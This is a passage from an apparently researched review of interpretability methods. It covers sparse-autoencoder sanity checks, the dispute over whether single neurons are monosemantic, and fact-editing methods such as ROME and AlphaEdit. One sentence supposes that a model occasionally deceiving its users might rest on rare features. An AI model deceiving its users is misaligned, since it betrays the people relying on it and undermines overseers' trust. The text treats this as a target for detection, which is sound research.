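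The descriptions scored about as well for the randomised versions of the largest model as for the trained one. For the smallest models, the randomised versions scored worse than the trained ones. Heap and colleagues also tested a version that replaced every occurrence of a word with a new list of random numbers, which removed even the word's identity. Scores for that version fell almost to chance.

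This last version is the closest equivalent of the dead salmon, and the tool correctly found almost nothing in it. The other random networks still received real text, in which each word always has the same code and any particular word is rare. Each input activation is therefore already a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, which is the structure an autoencoder is trained to find. Multiplying by random weights doesn't destroy this structure. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zero strengths and D holds the directions, then Wx = (WD)z, so the directions change but the same few strengths are active. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers can make activations look even sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

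So the autoencoders may have described the random networks correctly, as devices that pass words along. The features support this reading. One feature from a random network responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and the name of a lighting company. The automatic description wrongly gave it an abstract meaning, "individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something". By contrast, a feature from the trained model responded to several words related to economic development.

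Heap and colleagues measured this difference using entropy, which is higher when a feature's activity is spread more widely over different words. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that responds equally to eight words has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different words and still matched their descriptions. The autoencoders had therefore found something different in the trained model, but the average score it shared with the random ones hid this, which undermines the score's use as evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

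### Autoencoders with random parts

It is also possible to keep the trained model and randomise the autoencoder. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with activations from Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. In one version they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values, and in another they fixed the encoder. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.)

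These baselines scored close to ordinary autoencoders on common tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for automatic descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without changing others. Korznikov and colleagues argue that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

The strongest baseline is less random than it sounds. A cosine of 0.8 lets a direction turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to its starting point. Versions with completely fixed parts did clearly worse, explaining about 60% of the variation in activations, compared with 85% for a full autoencoder. Fixed directions scored only 0.57–0.62 on the editing test. Training improves the dictionary, but scores on some of the usual tests barely reflect this. Korznikov and colleagues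 present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of autoencoders in general.

Their other experiment does count directly against some autoencoders. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, about 20 active at a time, and trained four current autoencoder designs on these activations. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. Three found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, found 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, while a closely related design found 3 of the 3,200.

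A small change in the sparsity rule made the difference between near-total failure and near-total success. This bears on the common reply that negative results concern particular methods and that better ones will come. But the researchers could see the difference only because they had made the features themselves, and on a real model both designs would have looked equally good.

### Training the same autoencoder again

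If an autoencoder finds the features a model uses, a second one trained on the same data should find them too. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, varied only the random numbers from which training started. They paired the features of two autoencoders to maximize the overall similarity between pairs. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder and matching by decoder gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both.

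Two separately trained autoencoders shared 42% of their features on Pythia-160M, and 30% on Llama 3 8B with a dictionary of 131,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were intelligible, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another run had a similarity of 0.10, so a researcher who trained only that second autoencoder would have missed it.

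The overlap depends on the autoencoder's design and training. Earlier studies found that over 90% of features recur across training runs, but they used smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder, which Paulo and Belrose also found to be more stable. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, but that nobody should treat it as a list of the features the model truly uses.

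Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and measured how often each feature recurred. The average recurrence rate was about 75%, with most features recurring either in nearly every run or in almost none.

The unstable features also mattered less. They were active about 0.18% of the time, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. To allow for this, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but removing the unstable ones still harmed the model's predictions much less. Unstable features tended to be described in terms of spelling and punctuation, and stable features in terms of phrases and meanings.

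Although the unstable features did not recur individually, together they covered much the same region of activation space in each run, so they were not noise. Two autoencoders can therefore capture information from the same region but divide it into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new autoencoders from features that recurred in many runs, and these were more stable without being noticeably worse at reconstruction.

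The 75% and 30% figures come from different models and dictionary sizes, so they are compatible. But the trend with size is unwelcome, because the models people most want to understand are far larger than GPT-2 and need larger dictionaries. Rare features are also among the least likely to recur. Behavior that a model shows only occasionally, such as deceiving its users, could well depend on rare features, so a researcher who finds a "deception feature" in one autoencoder should check that it reappears in others.

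### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, as a clinical trial treats the effect of a drug. They would first state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure mistakes. Each candidate then has an error:

error = average, over the questions, of the gap between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

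For a circuit, researchers might ask how the output changes when they set a certain activation to zero. They would report the remaining error of the best candidate explanation and how much the result varies across data, random seeds and analysis choices. They would also compare the result with the same analysis on a suitable random network. If several explanations did equally well, they would report all of them.

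Corrections for multiple tests and margins of error guard against chance results. Comparisons with random networks help expose cases where researchers measure one thing and claim another, such as by treating a successful probe as proof that the model computes what the probe reads. Neither method can distinguish between circuits that fit equally well, and in a large network nobody knows beforehand which interventions will distinguish them.

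The paper argues against waiting for better methods, on the grounds that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines and limits on probe complexity, were statistical remedies that researchers introduced one at a time. That is true of those examples, but the TopK result shows that a change of method can also fix a failure outright. The proposal also lets researchers choose questions that favour their own explanation, as long as they disclose their choice. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

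McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, took a stricter approach by setting four numerical pass marks before analyzing a transformer with about 104,000 parameters that checks whether brackets match.

| What the explanation must match | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| The network's outputs | Average divergence below 0.0001 |
| Its weights, after allowing for harmless rearrangements | Largest mean squared error below 0.001 |
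| The effects of patching single components | Correlation above 0.99 |
| The loss after removing single components | Correlation above 0.99 |

Three of the four tests were nearly worthless for the network from which McCann had built the explanation. The explanation was an annotated copy of the network's own weights, so it matched them automatically. The two correlations were above 0.99 because the prediction method is mathematically equivalent to the measurement. McCann acknowledges this and reports that the originally planned method failed badly, with negative correlations in three of five networks. A pass mark fixed in advance offers little protection if the researcher can later replace the test with one that can't fail. Only the output test, which compared the network with the exact bracket-checking procedure, was informative. The network failed it, with a divergence 1.74 times the limit.

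The marks were more useful when McCann applied the explanation to networks trained from other random seeds. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, which counted as failures, though many papers might have treated them as partial agreement. McCann looked for the cause and found that the networks' activations differed mainly by a rotation. An autoencoder trained on one network was useless on another until McCann rotated the second network's activations to match the first's. It then worked almost as well as it did on the network it was trained on. The same held for nine copies of Pythia-70M trained from different seeds.

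## The dispute over whether single neurons have one meaning

An autoencoder's features can change from one training run to the next. Researchers accepted this partly because they saw no alternative, believing that a network's own neurons were too tangled to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire, who had helped establish this belief while at OpenAI, said it was wrong.

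### Why researchers gave up on neurons

The best-known polysemantic neuron was in InceptionV1, the image classifier with the curve detectors. It responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in the same network that seemed to explain such neurons. A car feature appeared to spread into a set of neurons that detected dogs. When they published the circuit in 2020, they suggested that the network was storing the car feature there so that later neurons could recover it.

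Recovery of this kind is possible in principle. Suppose one neuron responds to cars and poodles, and another to cars and terriers. A later neuron that adds their outputs gets 2 for a car but only 1 for either dog, so a threshold of 1.5 lets it detect cars. The network has stored three things in two neurons, each of which looks incoherent by itself.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues built small artificial networks in which features overlap like this. One arrangement they found was a pentagon, with five features in two dimensions, 72 degrees apart. A feature of strength 1 gives a reading of 1 along its own direction and 0.31 along each neighbouring one, and a threshold can remove the false readings. But if two features that aren't neighbours are active together, the absent feature between them gets the strongest reading, 0.62, while the two active ones get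 only 0.19 each. Superposition is therefore useful only if features are rarely active at the same time. Elhage and colleagues also warn that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

Studies of language models then seemed to confirm the worry. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic rated the neurons of a one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues studied how widely a model spreads each feature by training probes that could use only a limited number of neurons. Later researchers cite this work as further evidence that single neurons respond to unrelated inputs.

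If a network represents unrelated concepts in the same neurons wherever it can, its neurons reveal little until someone separates those concepts. Much of the field therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained autoencoders to do this.

### The car circuit, read again

Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, starts with that circuit. If the network were storing the car in the dog neurons, some later neuron should combine those neurons to recover the car. Cammarata now reports that "nothing reads that combination" and attributes the connections to ordinary generalisation and composition. He never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other published example.

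He has also changed his mind about the neuron that responds to cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, he now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. Researchers could test this as they tested the curve detectors, by showing the network V shapes that are not part of a cat or a car.

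The last layer of InceptionV1 had been the hardest to understand, with almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames faults in the architecture, which made the later layers "overflow", and weak tools, which made the neurons look less interpretable than they were. He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, adding architectural improvements that other researchers had since introduced to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

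Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which is a better test because the two hypotheses predict different results. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, individual neurons in the small versions should respond to unrelated things. Cammarata found that they responded to broader categories instead. A small network had one neuron for many kinds of car, while a larger one had separate neurons for particular kinds.

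The retrained network differs from the one that misled the field, so its tidy neurons show that mixed meanings were avoidable, not that the original neurons never had them. For that stronger claim, Cammarata relies on another experiment. He retrained the original architecture, which still produces messy deep layers, and tracked the least interpretable neurons he could find as they developed. They began responding to subjects close to the ones they already responded to.

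He calls this pattern "recursive generalization" and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who examined the neuron only after training would think it detected two unrelated things.

Someone could connect almost any two subjects in this way, so researchers need to know what would count as evidence against the idea. If a neuron's training history showed it jumping from spelling to volcanoes with nothing in between, that would be evidence of arbitrary packing. A chain of associations that researchers observe forming during training is much stronger evidence than one they invent afterward.

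### What the percentages count

Cammarata tentatively estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B mostly do a single job, though many also respond to a few closely connected things. He thinks roughly 7% do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand 2–4%.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the residual stream. One of them acts as a gate and is close to zero unless the gate is open, while the other can be positive or negative. The neuron then adds the product, times a fixed list of numbers w, to the residual stream:

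contribution = gate × signed value × w

With a gate of 2 and a signed value of −1.5, the neuron adds −3w. Its positive and negative activations therefore push the model in opposite directions, so it is reasonable to describe them separately. But counting poles makes the result look better than counting whole neurons would, because a neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would be clean in only 81% of neurons.

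Cammarata acknowledges how much the figures depend on such choices. The result changes with the depth of the layer, how far the researcher looks into weak activations, and what counts as "one thing", such as whether the same idiom in two languages is one job or two. A neuron for the Titanic responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The tool labelled this neuron as having unrelated jobs because it used only the preceding text, when the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. When Cammarata examined small samples more closely, considering only strong activations, he found that about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures. He included a single score mainly because early readers wanted one, and he advises against treating it as precise.

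The 1.7% and 90% figures therefore measure different quantities. The models, tools and standards all changed between them, and the essay's comparison doesn't separate the effects of those changes.

Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to neurons before Cammarata did. In January 2026, their paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reported that researchers need no more neurons than autoencoder features to describe a circuit. They also used neurons to trace circuits directly.

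### Goodfire's technical study

The essay's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), makes more limited claims and tests them more strictly. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model whose MLP layers contain many separate groups of neurons, called experts. A router selects a few experts for each token.

Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the average loss were 2, measured in natural logarithms, this rise would lower the typical probability of the correct next token by about 6%. That is a small effect for removing so many activations, although the model could fail badly in a few cases without changing the average much.

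Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons activated each neuron and which later ones used its output. When a neuron did the same job in the same way on many occasions, they grouped these occasions into a "mode". Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado had a rare extra mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so their position is milder than their essay's title suggests.

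Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote a description of each. Three tests checked the descriptions:

- A judge model used the description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- Researchers removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired at best.
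- The agents wrote new texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it looks, because random text is seldom about Colorado and a list of keywords might also do well. Passages about Utah would be a harder test. The replacement test is more demanding, since the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires on each token, and errors damage the model's predictions. The newly written texts show that the descriptions apply beyond the examples they came from, but they can't reveal unrelated triggers, because the agents wrote the texts to fit the descriptions.

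A description of a neuron can be accurate without describing anything the model learned, so it also matters to compare the network with a randomised one, as Heap and colleagues did for autoencoder features.

### Looking at what a neuron adds

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, shifted the question from what activates a neuron to what it contributes to the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* gives the example of a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the token "John" more likely. It activates for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John, the author of the fourth Gospel. Anyone who looks only at these inputs would call the neuron polysemantic, and an automatic description of the inputs that activate it doesn't mention the name.

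Shone and Dunlap answer three standard objections to studying neurons. One is that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Another is that representations change from layer to layer, but when Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to different layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers.

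The remaining objection is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked more narrowly for neurons that respond consistently to varied prompts about a single entity. In all seven models they examined, the candidate neurons were mostly in the early layers.

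This also suggests how a model could store more facts than it has neurons without superposition. A model with 1,000 neurons has about 166 million sets of three neurons, and each set can represent a different fact even if every neuron has one stable meaning.

But the "John" example supports both sides of the dispute. The two Johns share nothing but a name, so the neuron has a single meaning only if a shared word counts as a meaning. Its output is easy to name, but why it responds to these two contexts and not to others depends on the neurons before it.

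### Weak activations and unusual texts

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, and that descriptions of the neurons are also most accurate there. Whether researchers can ignore the middle 94% of activations depends on the model.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token when its loss was allowed to rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons (falling from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family) but a larger number of them.

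| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Goodfire's 7.8% figure also excludes an expert that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues did not prune. If that expert is counted, the same model keeps about 18% of its active neurons.

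The router may also account for some of the apparent selectivity. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that an expert's neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router sent to that expert. When they grouped the same tokens with a simple clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective. A neuron will look selective if it is tested only on text that has already been sorted. They have not run this check on the model that Goodfire studied, whose router depends much less on which token it is sorting.

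A steering experiment gives another reason to think that a label based on a neuron's strong activations may not hold for its weak ones. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks, depending on how strongly he applied it. A neuron also adds one fixed vector at varying strengths. But Hewitt trained his vector to behave this way, so his result doesn't show how often neurons do.

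The choice of texts also matters. Shone and Dunlap cite earlier work in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the dataset. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), testingthewaters asks what texts Goodfire used and suggests trying gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts and patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. The unexpected behaviours that first motivated the field are most likely to appear on inputs like these. testingthewaters also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's tests mostly measure whether a description predicts a neuron's activity, and a person could pass them without being able to predict anything the model writes.

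### Superposition in the residual stream

Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, superposition could still be common elsewhere in the model. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition as a network linearly representing more features than its activations have dimensions. A neuron can respond to several features without superposition. If two neurons represent "French" as (1, 1) and "law" as (1, −1), each neuron responds to both features, but there are only two features in two dimensions.

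In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need for compression is greatest, but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gain. She also cites a method for dividing a model's weights into parts. It found fewer active parts in the MLP layers than there were neurons.

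A rough calculation shows how large the interference could be. In a stream with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions have a typical cosine similarity of about 0.03. If 100,000 earlier neurons were all active at strength 1, their interference with one later neuron would typically add up to about 10, while a perfectly aligned neuron would contribute 1. If only 100 were active, the interference would add up to about 0.3, so sparse activity can keep it tolerable.

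The accidental connections remain in the weights either way, which is a problem for anyone hoping to read a circuit from the weights. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, point out that two components that are never active together on real text can still have a large weight between them. A researcher who has labelled both correctly may then wrongly conclude that one drives the other. Turner and colleagues still treated polysemantic neurons as an established fact in August 2026, two months before Cammarata's essay. They also acknowledge that Anthropic had earlier suggested, "without further evidence", that many unused connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku were interference. By their account, nobody could point to specific examples in a trained transformer before their study.

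### What the reversal shows

Defenders of the field can reasonably call this self-correction. Cammarata withdrew a conclusion that had helped build his reputation and gave reasons that others can check. Within six weeks, his colleagues had published measurements, Shone and Dunlap had tested related claims on other models, and inneratom-ai had shown that one of the main figures depended heavily on the choice of model.

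The 2020 interpretation implied that some later neuron recovered the car, and anyone with the network's weights could have looked for it. If Cammarata is right, the leading example of superposition in a real network failed its most obvious test, and nobody said so until October 2026, about six years later. The hypothesis had other support, including the counting argument about the residual stream, the toy networks and the poor scores of 2023. But the toy networks showed only that superposition can happen, and the scores showed that researchers couldn't describe the neurons, which would also be expected if their tools were bad.

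The new view could become accepted just as quickly. One researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. But Christopher Potts said it amounted to little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

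Labels for individual neurons do not explain what the neurons compute together. A perfect set of labels for the 286,000 neurons needed for one token would be as long as several novels, and there would still be about 40 billion pairs of neurons whose interactions might be important. Most behaviours probably depend on far fewer neurons, as the sparse circuits of Arora and colleagues suggest, but researchers still have to find those neurons and work out how they interact. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Labels can be useful without such understanding, and in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap use neurons to detect harmful text and steer models.

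Transluce had already used readable labels to repair the 9.11 mistake, but nobody learned from the labels how the model compares two decimals correctly.

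## Editing and steering a model through a located mechanism

Transluce corrected the 9.11 mistake by suppressing activations that seemed to cause it. If repairs like this worked reliably, an engineer could find where a model produces a behaviour, change that part and leave everything else alone. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly on facts, because they can replace a fact with a false one and check what else changes.

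### How ROME rewrites a fact

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, first looked for the activations that matter when GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls a fact. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching with three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers record every activation.
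2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the codes of the tokens that name the subject, and the model usually gets the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one token and one layer, and let the model finish.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token instead recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that the middle MLP layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence.

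Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the second weight matrix of an MLP layer, W, as a memory. The matrix receives a key k, which is the list of the layer's neuron activations, and returns a value Wk. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. They compute the key k\* for the Space Needle by averaging the neuron activations at the last token of its name over 50 short random openings.
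2. They search for a value v\* that would make the model answer "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. The search also penalises changes in how the model completes "Space Needle is a".
3. They change the matrix so that the key returns the new value:

new W = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

C summarises the keys that the layer receives on Wikipedia text. The formula also shows how far the edit spreads. For another subject with key k, the layer's output moves by this fraction of the intended change:

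(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*

Suppose there are only two neurons, C has no effect, the Space Needle's key is (1, 0) and the Eiffel Tower's key is (0.6, 0.8). The fraction is 0.6, so 60% of the change meant for the Space Needle also reaches the Eiffel Tower. In a real model, C⁻¹ reduces this spillover by turning the edit away from directions that many keys share.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time, including the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edited model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they reworded the prompt. On prompts about similar subjects, it gave the true answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer also inserted the false facts, but the model then gave the true answer the higher probability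 only 40.4% of the time on similar subjects. After the ROME edit, the model wrote that Curie had invented the first vaccine, while its description of another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer didn't change.

The edit is narrower than a person's change of mind. It changes the city the model gives for the Space Needle but not the landmark it gives for Seattle, which needs a separate edit. Still, edits worked best at the token and in the range of layers that causal tracing had picked out. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood how the model stores facts.

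### Does tracing show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues had compared averages over many facts, so Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked facts one by one. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, got right, and found that many seemed to be stored outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edit. Then they used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers. If tracing shows where the model stores a fact, editing that layer should work better than editing another.

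Edits did not work better where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6 the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

The 94.7% left tracing little to explain, but it probably reflects the last layer's failure more than anything else, because ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every other layer. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more room for tracing to help. But tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points, even on a task they had designed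 to resemble causal tracing.

Researchers often present a successful edit as proof that they found the right place in the model. If edits work just as well where tracing finds nothing, a successful edit doesn't prove this. Hase and colleagues concluded that a better understanding of models' mechanisms "may not always translate to insights about how to best change their behavior".

Defenders of tracing have several replies. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing reveals where training happened to put a fact, while an engineer is free to write the replacement somewhere else. Hase and colleagues suggest much the same explanation but find it puzzling, since later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones. (The two teams cite conflicting evidence on how much damage it does to reorder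 a transformer's layers.)

Hase and colleagues also accept that tracing helped to reveal the role of the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. So tracing narrowed the search to a type of component and a token, but it didn't help choose the layer for a particular fact. Their experiments covered only short English statements of fact, on two models that are small by current standards.

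### Edits through a dormant pathway

In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction in activation space can change a model's output as the researcher hoped, but through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

A network with three neurons shows how. It copies its input x to its output:

| Neuron | Activation on input x | Weight in the output |
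|---|---|---|
| P | x | 0 |
| Q | always 0 | 2 |
| R | x | 1 |

On input 1 the activations are (1, 0, 1) and the output is 1. On input 5 they are (5, 0, 5) and the output is 5. In both runs the output comes entirely from R. Suppose a researcher takes the direction in which P and Q rise equally and patches it from the run on 5 into the run on 1. This adds 2 to both P and Q, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

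The direction carries information about the input only because of P, which has no effect on the output. Its own effect on the output comes entirely from Q, which never changes on ordinary inputs. The patch still fully succeeds by the usual standard, so the researcher would report having found where the network represents its input.

Makelov and colleagues found cases like this in language models, both in a task about choosing the right name and in factual recall. They also connected these cases to rank-one edits such as ROME's. If an edit can work through a dormant pathway, it is less surprising that edits succeed at layers where tracing finds little effect.

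In 2024, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger, Christopher Potts and colleagues argued in reply that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also covered explanations that most researchers would want to keep. They attributed the examples from real models to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The complaint about breadth has some force. An MLP layer has so many more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions that typically at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space can't affect the stream. Almost any direction that a researcher finds there will therefore have a part with no effect on the stream.

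Nobody disputes the arithmetic of the example. Researchers can check for the problem by splitting the direction into the part that reaches the output and the part that doesn't, then seeing whether the first part varies on ordinary inputs. In the example, that part is Q, which is always zero. An engineer who only wants a different answer might not care which pathway produces it, but then wouldn't know what else might activate that pathway later, and so couldn't work out the side effects.

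### The damage from many edits

ROME changes one fact at a time, while an engineer who maintains a model would need thousands of changes. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads each edit over several layers and can handle many facts at once. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100 and got these results:

| Method | Prefers the new answer | Still right about similar subjects |
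|---|---|---|
| No edits | 7.9% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 67.9% |

Each score compares only two answers, so random guessing would score 50%. After 2,000 edits with ROME or MEMIT, Llama 3 scored close to 50%. MEMIT still scored 98.6% for new answers on GPT-J, so the damage depended on the model.

AlphaEdit, Fang and colleagues' method, restricts MEMIT to changes in W that preserve the outputs for the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. In the example with two neurons, suppose we want to preserve the output for the Eiffel Tower's key, (0.6, 0.8). The only direction at right angles to it is (0.8, −0.6). An edit that responds only to this direction leaves the Eiffel Tower's value unchanged, because its key has no component along it, but can still give the Space Needle its new value, because the Space Needle's key has a component of 0.8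 along it.

Fang and colleagues prove that such edits can't disturb the protected facts. Here the absence of side effects does follow from an account of the mechanism. But 100,000 keys leave few directions completely unused, so in practice the method also treats directions the keys barely use as free. The proof also doesn't cover facts outside the sample, and the score for similar subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9%.

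Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, nearly matched the original scores on the same three models after 2,000 edits. After 5,000 edits, however, all four models in their longer test preferred the new answer only 48–49% of the time. GPT-J recovered to 98% at 10,000 edits. They can't explain this recovery, which may be an evaluation error. Llama 3's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

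AlphaEdit also worked on Qwen2.5 but failed on Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each MLP layer before adding it to the residual stream, and Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this breaks the method's assumption that an edit simply adds to the stream. The edited models also often wrote incoherent text, even when they ranked the right answers above the alternatives. Suresh and Hariharan couldn't determine whether the method or its published code was responsible.

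Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, protect something more general than a list of facts, namely the model's loss on a sample of ordinary text. If an edit changes the weights by d, the loss on that text rises by roughly

½ dᵀHd

where H measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose the curvature is 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. A step of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 in the sharp direction but by only 0.00005 in the flat one. CrispEdit fine-tunes the model on the new facts and removes the sharp directions from every step.

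Ikram and colleagues also used a stricter test. Earlier evaluations often fed the model the beginning of the correct answer, which inflates the score. Here the model had to write its own answer, and another model judged it. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after 3,000 edits from one dataset:

| Method | Gives the new answer | MMLU | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 2.1% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
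| MEMIT | 0.1% | 22.9% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1% | 52.7% | 45.5% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 69.5% | 69.5% | 75.5% |
| CrispEdit | 80.5% | 69.5% | 76.0% |

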